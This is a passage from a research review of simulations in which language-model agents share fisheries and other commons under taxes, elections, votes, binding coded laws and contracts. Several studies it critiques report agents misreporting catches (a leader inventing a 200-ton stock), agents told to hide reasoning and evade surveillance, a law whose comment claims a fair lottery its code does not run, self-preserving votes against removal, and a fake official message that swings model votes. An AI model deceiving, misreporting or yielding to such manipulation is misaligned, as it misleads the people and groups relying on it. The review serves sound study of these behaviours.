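This market is not a commons, and the enforcer's task was to break up cooperation between the firms. But the case is relevant because agents could not trigger a penalty by accusing a competitor. A fishery enforcer that worked this way would need a definite catch limit, which Ye and Steinhardt's rules do not provide.

A central enforcer can also misbehave if it is a language model. In the simulated governments of *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), GPT-5-mini agents acted corruptly in 30% to 75% of runs, depending on how the government divided authority.

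### Taxes in a river basin

A tax discourages overuse without anyone accusing or removing the offender. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, included one in a model of the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia, first released in 2025. Nine households live along a river that ends in a lake, and each decides every year how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households have first access to the water, and downstream households to the fish. Irrigation leaves less water for farmers further down and for the lake, where the fish need it to reproduce. Each simulation covers 100 years.

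The researchers compared several ways of generating the farmers' decisions. In one, language models play the farmers. In the version with the tax, a language model instead reads a description of the basin and identifies the games the farmers are playing, and human experts refine those games. An ordinary program then finds a Nash equilibrium for each pair of neighbours. The researchers call this expert-guided LLM-EGTA, after empirical game-theoretic analysis, which combines simulation with solving games.

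Each farmer in a pair has this payoff:

crop income + fishing income − irrigation and living costs − τ × (own planned fields + neighbour's planned fields) × own planned fields

The last term is the tax, and τ is its rate. If τ is 0.25 and both farmers plan 4 fields, the tax is 0.25 × 8 × 4 = 8. Planning a fifth field raises it to 11.25. Each additional field adds more tax than the one before, and more still if the neighbour also plans many. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, meaning a charge that makes people pay for the harm they do to others.

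| How farmers' decisions were made | Poorest household's budget, year 100 | Richest household's budget, year 100 | Share combining farming and fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, no tax | −246 | 3,310 | 6.3% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100% |
| Language models as farmers, no tax (nine set-ups) | −7,133 to −970 | 1,572 to 3,250 | 0% to 10.1% |

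Without the tax, the three households furthest upstream grew steadily richer, while the other six were in debt within ten years. With the tax, the farmers' plans stayed within what the river and lake could support, and every household kept both farming and fishing. Even the richest household ended with more than in the untaxed version.

The poorest household finished in debt in all nine set-ups with language-model farmers, which combined three models with three personalities (altruistic, balanced and selfish). Altruism had inconsistent effects. It helped DeepSeek-R1, whose poorest household ended at −1,204 instead of −7,133. But in another version, where language models also chose the farmers' moves within the games that a model had identified, GPT-OSS-20B's poorest household did worse with altruistic farmers (−3,122) than with selfish ones (−895).

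Shi, Frantz and colleagues conclude that changing payoffs works better than telling language models how to behave. Their experiment does not establish this, because no language model faced the tax. They tested it on a program built to find the best choice given the taxed payoffs, whereas a language model might ignore or miscalculate the tax. A direct test would impose the same tax on the language-model farmers.

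No authority inside the simulation set or collected the tax, since the researchers fixed the rate. A separate version included a national authority, which predicted the river's flow from the previous 20 years and gave every household the same number of fields. This version had the second-highest overall wealth, but the fish declined first, and farming later collapsed because the authority had predicted the flow badly. The tax may be less sensitive to such errors, since the mixed economy survived at rates of both 0.25 and 1.

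## Does electing a leader or voting on a harvest limit help?

The researchers set the river tax, and in the reporting systems a separate mechanism decided which agents to remove. A group can also make its own decisions by voting. In a non-binding vote, the agents elect a leader or adopt a limit, but each still chooses its own catch and faces no automatic penalty for ignoring the result. In Rehm's fishery, by contrast, a program carries out the laws that the agents pass.

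Like talk, a non-binding vote could help by leading agents to expect restraint from one another. It also selects one limit from several proposals.

### How elections work in AgentElect

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) introduces AgentElect, a fishery based on GovSim. The lake again holds 100 tons, but after each harvest the program multiplies the remaining fish by a random number between 1 and 3, up to that limit. The stock doubles on average, as in GovSim, but in a bad month it hardly grows. A run lasts up to six monthly cycles. Most groups have eight agents, so when the stock doubles, each can safely take 6.25 tons from a full lake.

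Four of the agents are candidates. Each receives a private social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much someone cares about others' gains compared with their own. There are four types:

- Altruistic candidates give up some of their own gain to help others.
- Prosocial candidates want everyone to do well, including themselves.
- Individualistic candidates care only about their own gain.
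- Competitive candidates want to do better than everyone else.

Each cycle has five steps.

1. Every candidate publishes an agenda with its principles, its plan for quotas and its approach to enforcement.
2. The other agents vote, and the winner becomes leader.
3. Every agent, including the leader, chooses its own catch.
4. The leader reports the catches and leads a discussion of up to 50 remarks.
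5. The agents record what they want to remember, and the fish regrow.

The researchers tested three kinds of group with elections. Balanced groups had one altruistic, one prosocial, one individualistic and one competitive candidate. Another kind had an extra prosocial candidate instead of the competitive one, and the third had an extra individualistic candidate instead of the altruistic one. For comparison, some groups had a permanent leader of one of the four types, and others had no leader.

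The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers also ran groups of twenty with GPT-4.1. The instructions told agents to be honest about their reasoning in half the runs, and allowed them to hide their reasoning and manipulate public information in the rest. Ten repetitions of every combination made 640 runs in total.

### What changed when groups had elections

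The researchers report that groups with elections scored 55.4% higher on social welfare than groups without leaders, and their lakes lasted 128.6% longer. Social welfare seems to be the group's total catch in tons, since groups that emptied the lake in the first cycle scored exactly 100. The table shows welfare, then survival time in cycles.

| Model, group size and prompt | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader |
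|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 118 / 1.9 | 179 / 4.5 | 221 / 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 118 / 1.9 | 168 / 4.1 | 197 / 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 153 / 3.5 | 178 / 5.4 | 173 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 127 / 3.4 | 133 / 3.3 | 166 / 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 100 / 1.0 | 161 / 5.6 | 173 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 100 / 1.0 | 134 / 3.1 | 135 / 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 114 / 5.9 | 213 / 5.7 | 224 / 6.0 |
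| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 129 / 5.2 | 206 / 5.8 | 211 / 6.0 |

The detailed results suggest smaller gains than the headline figures. Averaged over the eight rows, the lake lasted 4.7 cycles with elections and 3.0 without a leader, a 58% increase, and welfare was 43% higher with elections. Averaging the eight percentage gains instead gives 45% for welfare and 122% for survival time, which is closer to the published figures. But the survival average depends heavily on GPT-4.1's honest groups of twenty, whose survival time rose 460%, from 1.0 cycle to 5.6.

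With the honest prompt, Gemini's groups kept fish in the lake for almost the full six cycles without a leader, but caught only 114 tons between them. Groups with elections survived about as long and caught nearly twice as much, taking fish that leaderless groups had left in the lake.

Groups with elections also divided the catch less equally than groups with permanent leaders. GPT-4o's honest groups scored 0.79 out of 1 on equality with elections and 0.97 with a permanent prosocial leader. The candidates' personalities probably explain much of this difference. In the balanced groups, competitive candidates took 11.5 tons per cycle and altruistic ones took 4.7. Compared with leaderless groups, groups with elections divided the catch more equally for GPT-4o and Gemini but less equally for GPT-4.1.

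### Elections or cooperative candidates?

The higher scores do not show that elections themselves helped, because the leaderless groups also lacked the candidates. A balanced group of eight included two agents whose personalities made them care about the others' catches, while the leaderless groups had no such agents.

The agendas may also have helped, whoever won, because candidates publish them before the first harvest and some include numbers. One altruistic candidate, for example, explained that a limit of 40 tons would give each of the eight agents 5 tons. Unlike GovSim's discussions, an agenda can therefore show agents a safe catch in time for the first harvest.

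Elections were not necessary. Lakes lasted longer under a permanent prosocial leader than under elected leaders in all eight rows of the table, and welfare was higher in seven. With GPT-4o and the honest prompt, welfare was 220.6 with a permanent leader and 178.6 with elections.

To isolate the effect of elections, researchers could give every group the same four candidates and agendas, then choose a leader by vote in some groups, choose one by lottery in others, and leave the rest without a leader. If the groups with a lottery did as well as those with a vote, the benefit would come from having a leader. If the groups without a leader also did as well, the benefit would come from the candidates or their agendas.

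*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) offers some evidence that it matters whether a group recognises a leader. Its agents play *Port of Mars*, a game in which they pursue individual goals while keeping a shared settlement alive. Groups survived most often when the game announced the leader, and much less often in a version called "unaware", where the researchers think leadership probably had no effect. However, the agents did not elect anyone in these comparisons, and maintaining a settlement is only loosely similar to sharing a fishery.

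The two studies differ on altruistic leaders. In *Port of Mars*, groups survived less often when more altruistic players led them. In AgentElect, the lake lasted all six cycles in 84% of runs with a permanent altruistic leader, but those groups could be far too cautious. Under an altruistic leader, groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents with the deceptive prompt preserved the lake every time but caught only 103 tons in total, barely more than they would have caught by emptying it in the first month.

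### Protection from bad leaders

Elections are most useful when nobody knows in advance which agent would make a good leader. Under a permanent competitive leader, the lake collapsed in the first cycle of nearly every run. These leaders took an average of 23 to 65 tons per cycle, depending on the model and group size. Balanced groups also contained a competitive agent, but their lakes lasted 4.7 cycles on average.

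The researchers also compared elections with the average result under the four permanent leaders, which is roughly what a group could expect if it drew its leader's type at random. Groups with elections scored 16.7% higher on welfare and survived 35.5% longer. A designer would therefore do better to appoint a prosocial agent if they could identify one, and to hold an election otherwise.

The voters usually avoided selfish candidates. In balanced groups, prosocial and altruistic candidates dominated the vote, and competitive candidates often received no votes at all. Individualistic candidates did better with Gemini, especially when agents were allowed to deceive.

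However, the candidates made this an easy test. One individualistic candidate, which was allowed to deceive, announced in its agenda that its primary focus was to catch as many fish as possible. It added that it would support surveillance of the others and look for ways to evade it itself. The experiment shows that voters avoid openly selfish candidates, but it hardly tests whether they can detect one that hides its aims.

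Permission to deceive affected the three models very differently. It made little difference to Gemini's groups with elected leaders, whose welfare fell from 213 to 206. Among GPT-4.1's groups of eight, survival time with elections fell from 5.4 cycles to 3.3, which was no better than having no leader. GPT-4o's average fell only slightly, but elections gave little protection to its groups with two individualistic candidates and a competitive one, which lasted 1.8 cycles, down from 3.9 with the honest prompt.

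Deception is dangerous here partly because the leader reports the harvest and, unlike GovSim's moderator, can gain fish by misreporting it. In one run, the agents asked for 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The competitive leader listed those catches correctly but subtracted them from an invented stock of 200 tons and announced that 56 remained.

### Leaders with and without power

AgentElect's leaders can propose quotas but cannot enforce them. They often promise fines or suspensions in their agendas, although the game has no mechanism for either. In one discussion, Kate, a prosocial leader, criticised Jack, an individualistic agent, for taking 10 tons. Jack replied that he would keep pursuing his own best outcome while the rules were loose, and asked how the group would set and enforce quotas.

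Agents can also persuade a leader to raise the limit. In another discussion, Julia, an altruistic leader, proposed 4.1 tons each. Jack, who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6. Several others supported him, and Julia raised her proposal to 5 tons and then 5.5. For eight agents, that increased the total from 33 tons to 44. A full lake can usually support this catch, but the remaining 56 tons will refill it only if the random growth factor is about 1.8 or higher.

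A leader's lack of power also limits the harm it can do. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what happens when one agent does have special power over the catch, without an election. Four agents share a pool worth $120, which doubles after each harvest up to that ceiling, for up to twelve rounds. They cannot talk. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 a round. Borah compared it with three others:

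- A boss has the same $30 limit but chooses after seeing what the other three took.
- A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left.
- A lying king can do the same, and also announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not, before the others choose.

Borah ran eleven models five times in each version. Compared with the equal version, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie.

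Taking everything was usually a bad choice even for the king. An agent receives one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. If the king then takes the $75, it gets 25 points and the game ends. If it takes only $15, it gets 20 points, 5 for the money it took and 15 for the remaining $60, and the pool refills. Repeating this for twelve rounds would earn it 240 points.

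Some models still took most of the pool. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and ended every run in the first round, even though the model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 problems of a written test. GPT-4o's kings preserved the pool in every run. In the run Borah shows in detail, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last.

Borah's experiment shows that AgentElect's results may not apply to leaders who have more access to the resource than everyone else. No boss or king in the experiment is elected, so it cannot show whether voters would choose restrained ones.

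### Voting on a norm

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes another fishery, where agents vote on what everyone should do rather than on who should lead. Unlike GovSim's agents, they do not know how the fish regrow or exactly how their actions affect their payoffs, so they have to learn from experience.

Ten villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its harvest is:

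h = α × e × R

Here e is the agent's effort, R is the number of fish in the lake and α is the efficiency of fishing. The same effort therefore brings in fewer fish as the lake empties. If S fish remain after everyone has harvested, the next round begins with:

S + r × S × (1 − S/K)

K is the lake's capacity of 300, and r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when 150 fish remain. The lake then gains 45 fish, or 4.5 per agent, in the rich environment, where r is 0.6, and 15 fish, or 1.5 per agent, in the harsh one, where r is 0.2.

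After harvesting, an agent can punish one other villager. Its wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth + harvest − food − γ × (1 if it punished someone) − β × (1 if someone punished it)

Every agent needs the same amount of food each round. An agent gives up γ to punish another agent, which then loses β. At the standard β of 10, a punished agent loses more than two rounds of its sustainable harvest, even in the rich environment.

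An agent starves if its wealth falls below zero. The researchers count a run as collapsed if the fish run out or even one agent starves. Groups can therefore fail by fishing too little as well as too much, so a short survival time does not always mean overuse.

The agents see one another's effort and wealth, so they can learn from those who prosper. Each then updates its own strategy and proposes a policy for the community in a sentence or two. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning text appears in everyone's instructions the next round. No program checks whether the agents follow it, and they judge for themselves whom to punish.

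Gupta and colleagues started some groups with altruistic strategies, such as preserving the lake for future generations, some with selfish ones, such as maximising the catch while fish are abundant, and some with a mix of both. They tested seven models, with ten runs in each condition and a limit of 50 rounds. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1's groups survived longest and often reached the limit, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. In the harsh environment, groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their initial strategies, but groups of larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic.

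### Voting and learning from success

To find out what helped the groups survive, the researchers removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. They ran each version 180 times, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The table shows the average number of rounds the groups survived.

| | Agents cannot learn from others' success | Agents can learn from others' success |
|---|---|---|
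| No vote | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Vote on a shared norm | 27.1 | about 23 |

Gupta and colleagues do not give an average for the complete version, but the overall average of 21.0 rounds implies about 23 rounds. Voting alone therefore did better than voting combined with learning from others. Learning from the most successful agents can be harmful in a fishery, because the richest agent may have overfished the most. Agents that imitate it do well for a few rounds and then run out of fish.

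This is better evidence for voting than AgentElect provides, because groups with and without the vote had the same models and the same initial strategies. However, not every model benefited. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32.3.

Voting alone worked best in groups that began with selfish strategies, which lasted 38.2 rounds on average. The researchers' statistical test compares this with 27.1 rounds, the average for all groups that only voted, so it does not support their claim that voting alone beat the complete version in this case. The two averages imply that mixed and altruistic groups lasted about 21.5 rounds with voting alone.

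Agents in this game also have to eat, which helps explain why selfish groups survived longest. Gupta and colleagues found that altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes starved in the rich environment because they caught too little. Groups that start by fishing heavily avoid that problem and can then vote to cut back. So the 38.2 rounds are not evidence that voting turned selfish agents into altruists.

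### The punishment test

The study's evidence on punishment comes from agents that follow fixed mathematical rules, not from language models. Each rule-based agent has some probability of inspecting a random villager and, if that villager has caught more than the group's limit, some probability of punishing it. The limit is the median of the numbers the agents propose. If five agents proposed 3, 4, 5, 6 and 14 fish, the limit would be 5, and the agent that proposed 14 could not raise it by proposing 40 instead.

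Gupta and colleagues kept punishment available throughout for some groups of ten language-model agents and switched it off in round 15 for others. Without punishment, cooperation declined quickly and the fish ran out sooner. In further runs at moderate growth rates, stronger penalties usually but not always helped.

These results provide little evidence about whether language models would enforce a norm at a loss to themselves. The rule-based agents do not decide whether punishing is worthwhile, and the parameters are set so that they lose nothing by punishing. This removes the incentive to leave punishment to others, which is the problem SanctSim was designed to study. The experiments with language models kept punishment available in every version, so they do not isolate its effect.

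The researchers also describe the altruistic and selfish rule-based agents inconsistently. They say altruists punish more, but the parameter list gives altruists a punishment probability of at most 10% and selfish agents one of 40% to 50%. If the list is correct, differences between these groups do not come from altruists enforcing the rules more strictly.

### What the agents voted for

Sample norms from the rich environment show groups revising bad policies. Both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending the maximum effort of 1.0, in the mistaken belief that this was sustainable. By round 10, the DeepSeek group had cut its target to 0.6. The GPT-4o group moved more slowly, to 0.9 in round 10, 0.8 in round 20 and 0.6 in round 30. (Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, which fits only the later rounds.)

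In round 40, the DeepSeek group adopted a policy requiring villagers to pay part of their wealth into a common pool. By round 50, it wanted strict effort limits, penalties and support for two particular villagers. The game let agents punish one another, but they had no way to pay into a pool or transfer wealth. A binding vote could have put such a policy into effect, as in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, where a majority can return an offender's catch to the lake.

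## What happens when agents write and enact binding laws?

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's fishery with binding votes, agents write their laws as short computer programs. If a law caps catches at 8 tons, for example, the simulation takes back whatever an agent catches above that, unless the agents have voted for a milder penalty.

### From debate to law

Five agents running on the same model fish for up to twelve rounds, and each needs 7 tons a round. An agent that catches less has to draw on its savings. If those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. Each round has six steps.

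1. Every agent chooses its catch.
2. The agents discuss what rules they need.
3. Each agent may write one law in the programming language Python. The law can use information such as the stock, the lake's capacity and past catches. It can change catch caps, penalties, savings, a shared treasury and the membership of the group.
4. The simulation tries out each law on a copy of the current game. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing, make it impossible for an agent to reach 7 tons, or remove everyone. The author sees what went wrong and has two chances to fix it.
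5. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of each law and the changes it would make at once, such as a new cap or the removal of a named agent. It does not show the code.
6. The simulation enacts the laws that a majority supports and runs them again every round until the agents repeal or amend them. The agents then record what they want to remember.

The trial run tests a law only against the current state of the game, so a faulty law can pass. One group of Mistral Small 4 agents enacted a law to top up poor members' savings from the treasury, but the code never subtracted the payments from the treasury. Nobody was poor during the trial run, so the error did not show up. Whenever a member did need help, the rule against creating resources would cancel the payment.

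### Three lakes

Rehm tested three settings that differ only in how many fish the lake can hold. The fish double each round, as in GovSim.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Need of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 100 tons | 50 | 35 |
| Just enough | falls from 100 to 65 | falls to 32.5, average 35 | 35 |
| Too little | falls from 100 to 56 | falls to 28, average about 32 | 35 |

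In the middle setting, all five agents can survive if they save the early surplus for later. In the harshest setting, even a full lake eventually supports only four agents, so the group must find resources outside the lake, remove a member or let someone starve.

The main measure is the share of runs that last all twelve rounds without anyone starving. Rehm calls this "intact-community survival", but removals do not count against it, so a run in which the group expels four members and the fifth survives is still a success.

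Eight models from four companies each played five runs per condition, so every percentage in the next table is based on 40 runs. The groups without laws could still talk.

| Setting | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws | Someone left after twelve rounds, without laws | Someone left after twelve rounds, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
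| Just enough | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Too little | 0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Law-making seems to help when fish are ample, but the evidence is weak. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. In 12 pairs only the group with laws avoided starvation, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did. That difference is statistically significant on its own (p = .035), but it was one of six such tests, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211, so the improvement could be due to chance. Neither measure changed significantly in the two harsher settings.

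The results for individual models add to the doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, which accounts for almost half of the overall gain of nine successful runs. GPT-5.4 Nano gained one success, but its agents proposed only nine laws across all three settings and passed none. Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one with laws.

Mistral Large 3 groups never avoided starvation in the ample setting, with or without laws, but the reason was different. The groups without laws preserved the lake in every run and never took more than the sustainable catch. Some members starved because they caught too little, although the lake could have fed all of them.

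### Which laws passed

Across the three settings, agents proposed 2,171 valid laws and enacted 531. The table counts any law that could remove a member as a removal law, even if it also capped catches.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare, such as support for poor members | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
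| Removal only if some later condition is met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that agents were protected from removal because removal laws were voted down, not because agents refrained from drafting them. In the harshest setting, agents proposed 118 laws whose ballots named at least one agent for removal, and passed two. Agents facing removal voted for these laws 6% of the time. Those who would have stayed voted for them only 18% of the time, so self-preservation does not fully explain the result.

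Agents often came to oppose laws they had written. Almost all removal laws selected members by a general rule, such as low catches or position in a list, and the trial run then showed whom the rule would remove. In the harshest setting without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own law 66% of the time if it removed only others, but 19% of the time if it also removed them.

The voters may also have had good reasons to vote no. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have removed two or more members at once, although one removal would have been enough if the group had acted while the lake was full. Only one of the 91 passed. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote it, and it removed four of the five members, including its author. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program chose members by how long they had been in the game. Three of the four agents facing removal voted for it. That run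 was the only one of the 40 with laws in the harshest setting to finish without starvation, so the 2.5% in the results table comes from a single run in which one agent was left to fish alone.

GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano also had trouble at the drafting stage, proposing no removal laws in any setting until Rehm turned on extended reasoning.

Agents in the study by Niranjani and colleagues wrote milder rules, which were not binding. One rule called for automatic deductions from players who contributed too little, but no program carried out the deductions, so players read the rule and decided whether to comply.

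### What helped when there was too little fish

Rehm tested three changes in the harshest setting: letting the models reason at length, starting the treasury with 100 units, and allowing one agent to enact laws without a vote.

| Condition | Runs without starvation | Removal laws enacted | Average number of agents left after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 | 0.45 |
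| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 | 0.82 |
| Majority vote, stocked treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 | 1.40 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 32 of 32 | 0.47 |

Extended reasoning produced the same success rate as the treasury but in the opposite way, with all eleven successes involving the removal of members. Agents passed laws of every type more readily, enacting 62% of proposals instead of 24%. GPT-5.4 Nano, which had proposed no removals without extended reasoning, proposed 39 removal laws with it and passed 29. But extended reasoning hurt Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose groups lasted less than three rounds on average, compared with more than ten without it.

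With the stocked treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. At the lake's lowest capacity, five agents need 7 tons a round more than the lake can replace, and 100 units would cover that gap for fourteen rounds. But the agents still had to pass a law to distribute the money. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, and the other five models in none. The result is also weak evidence that better government helps, because the treasury made the group richer.

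A shared reserve does not necessarily protect a group. In the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents drained their reserve, but each decided for itself how much to request, without a figure for the reserve's sustainable yield. In Rehm's game, agents needed a majority to take anything from the treasury.

The single ruler enacted every removal law, but the improvement over majority rule was not statistically significant (p = .062). Four of its six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B and two from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so removing the vote was not enough for most models. Rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities (3.27 compared with 3.73), so their results may partly reflect less law-making. The improvements with extended reasoning (p = .006) and the treasury (p = .002) were significant and would remain so after correction for three comparisons.

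Early removal may work better than late removal. All seven groups that first removed a member by round three finished without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. But groups that were already doing well may have been quicker to pass laws.

### The same removal on different ballots

In the original runs, laws that would remove someone only under a future condition passed more often than laws that would remove someone immediately. The two kinds of law also differed in other ways, so Rehm took one real law and changed only a few details. When the stock is low, this law limits each agent's catch to what that agent needs to survive, then removes any agent that still cannot meet its needs.

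In one version, the stock was already low enough to trigger the law, so the ballot listed the removal of a named agent as an effect. In another, the law would take effect only if the stock fell to 10 tons, so the ballot listed no effects. For comparison, Rehm wrote two versions that protected the same agent by raising its catch cap. The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes on these four versions and a fifth.

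| What the law does to the selected agent | Approval if it acts now and the ballot names the agent | Approval if it acts later and the ballot names nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Protects it | 60.1% | 63.0% |

Approval was 52 percentage points lower for laws that removed the agent than for laws that protected it when the laws took effect immediately, but only 8 points lower when they were deferred. The contrast was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected immediate removal in all 60 votes and approved deferred removal in all 60. GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

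These versions differ in both timing and naming, so a follow-up with 1,913 usable votes varied the two separately.

| When the removal happens | Agent named | Agent not named |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Later | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delay had a larger effect than naming the agent to be removed. Naming mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. It then cut approval of a deferred removal by 39 points, compared with about 5 when the ballot named someone else.

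The voters had not overlooked the removal. The ballot summary mentioned it, as did two-thirds of the voters' written reasons for their votes on the deferred law. Voters who saw the full code instead of the summary approved fewer laws overall, but still favoured the deferred removal over the immediate one, by 35% to 4%.

Rehm argues that the form of the choice influenced the agents more than their ethical beliefs did. But delaying a removal changes the policy as well as how it is presented. A deferred law harms nobody unless the lake almost collapses, and a voter can sensibly accept that risk while rejecting a removal that is certain to happen. In the original runs, agents enacted 66 deferred removal laws, and only 24 of the groups that enacted them later removed anyone. Waiting also makes a removal less useful, since 10 tons of fish can feed only one agent for a round.

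In a separate experiment with 5,760 votes, Rehm added short notes to the instructions for voting on a law that would immediately remove one named agent. Without a note, agents accepted their own removal in 4% of votes when fish were ample and 34% when there were too few. When there were too few fish, a note praising sacrifice for the community raised acceptance to 91%, while one telling agents to put their own survival first cut it to 2.5%. The note praising sacrifice also endorsed removal and promised the group's survival as the reward, so the 91% figure does not measure altruism alone.

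When the law would remove another agent, procedural requirements reduced approval more than a warning about harm did. A note that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by 10 points, while a note requiring a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning lowered it by 28. The law met none of those conditions, so agents may have rejected it simply because it broke the stated rules.

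False information could also change the vote. Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when fish were ample. The most effective message was a fake official correction claiming that fish were scarce and that the victim had consented and would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37.

### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also bind themselves through contracts. *Get It in Writing* (2022) tested this on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and are not language models. One agent proposed payments that depended on what the others did, and any agent could veto the contract. The payments could make useful work, such as clearing trash, worthwhile for agents that would otherwise leave it to others.

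*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation among language models. It used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, none of which has a resource that can be depleted. Six models were told to maximise their own points and played one another in every possible combination, three times each.

To form a contract, each agent proposes a payment for every possible action. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning one takes effect only if every agent signs it. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps one point or contributes it. Every contribution gives each player half a point, so contributing leaves a player half a point worse off. Suppose a contract requires anyone who does not contribute to give up one point, split equally between the other two. If the other two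 contribute, a player now gets 1.5 points by contributing and 1 by refusing.

A mediator makes decisions for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan published in advance. It might contribute for all three agents if all of them delegate, and for none of them otherwise. Under this plan, an agent can delegate without the risk of contributing while another agent does not. As with contracts, the agents propose plans and vote on them.

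In the table, 0% is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff when everyone does. The public goods figures are average payoffs converted to this scale.

| Arrangement | All four games | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% |
| Records of partners' past behaviour (two versions) | 23% and 32% | 10% and 17% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 33% |
| Mediator | 70% | 47% |
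| Contract | 80% | 88% |

Mediators did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the more successful models, cooperation rose to almost full levels under both contracts and mediators.

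Contracts can raise the group's total and still leave a member worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had cooperated. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between repetitions.

CoopEval's results are most relevant to a fishery with enough for everyone, where a contract could make overfishing unprofitable. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can support an outcome that is better for every player than the selfish one. Their proof does not cover removing an agent that cannot survive elsewhere, because that agent does not benefit, and payments between members cannot add fish to the lake. A fishery contract would also be harder to write, because the safe catch changes with the stock, while each CoopEval contract covers one decision with at most four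 possible actions per player. A program like those in Rehm's game can recalculate the limit every round. It also needs only a majority, while a single refusal cancels a CoopEval contract.

Writing an agreement as code can make it more effective. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, each spending its own coloured chips to move. Agents could promise to spend chips on some of each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of these promises on average. Across six models and 80 boards, contracts enforced by a program raised the pair's score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

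Contracts in ordinary language, which another language model interpreted during play, could leave agents worse off than having no contract. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both agents finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded one and 46% with one in ordinary language. Both types of contract covered about 1.3 of the two chips each agent needed, so the agents usually still had to trade. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed about half as many further trades as those with coded ones, and often refused offers because they treated their contract as sufficient.

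## Which institutions withstand a greedy newcomer?

A greedy newcomer is an agent told to maximise its own gain that joins a group which has already settled on restraint. A contract that one refusal can cancel works only if every agent wants an agreement, and the newcomer may not want one. The group can fish less to make up for what the newcomer takes, try to persuade it to take less, or use a rule that overrides its choice.

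### How much the others can make up for

Five agents can safely take 50 tons a month from GovSim's full lake of 100. If a newcomer takes 30 tons, the other four must cut their catch to 5 tons each, half the usual amount, to keep the lake full. If the newcomer takes more than 50, the lake shrinks even if the others take nothing.

The four can cut back in time only if they know beforehand that the newcomer will take a large catch. In GovSim all the agents choose at the same time, so a settled group will probably take its usual 10 tons each in the newcomer's first month and learn of the large catch afterwards. By then the lake holds fewer fish, so the group can safely catch less.

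| Newcomer's catch (tons) | Safe catch for each of the others if they foresee it | Lake next month if they each take 10 | Safe catch for each of them that month if the newcomer repeats its catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
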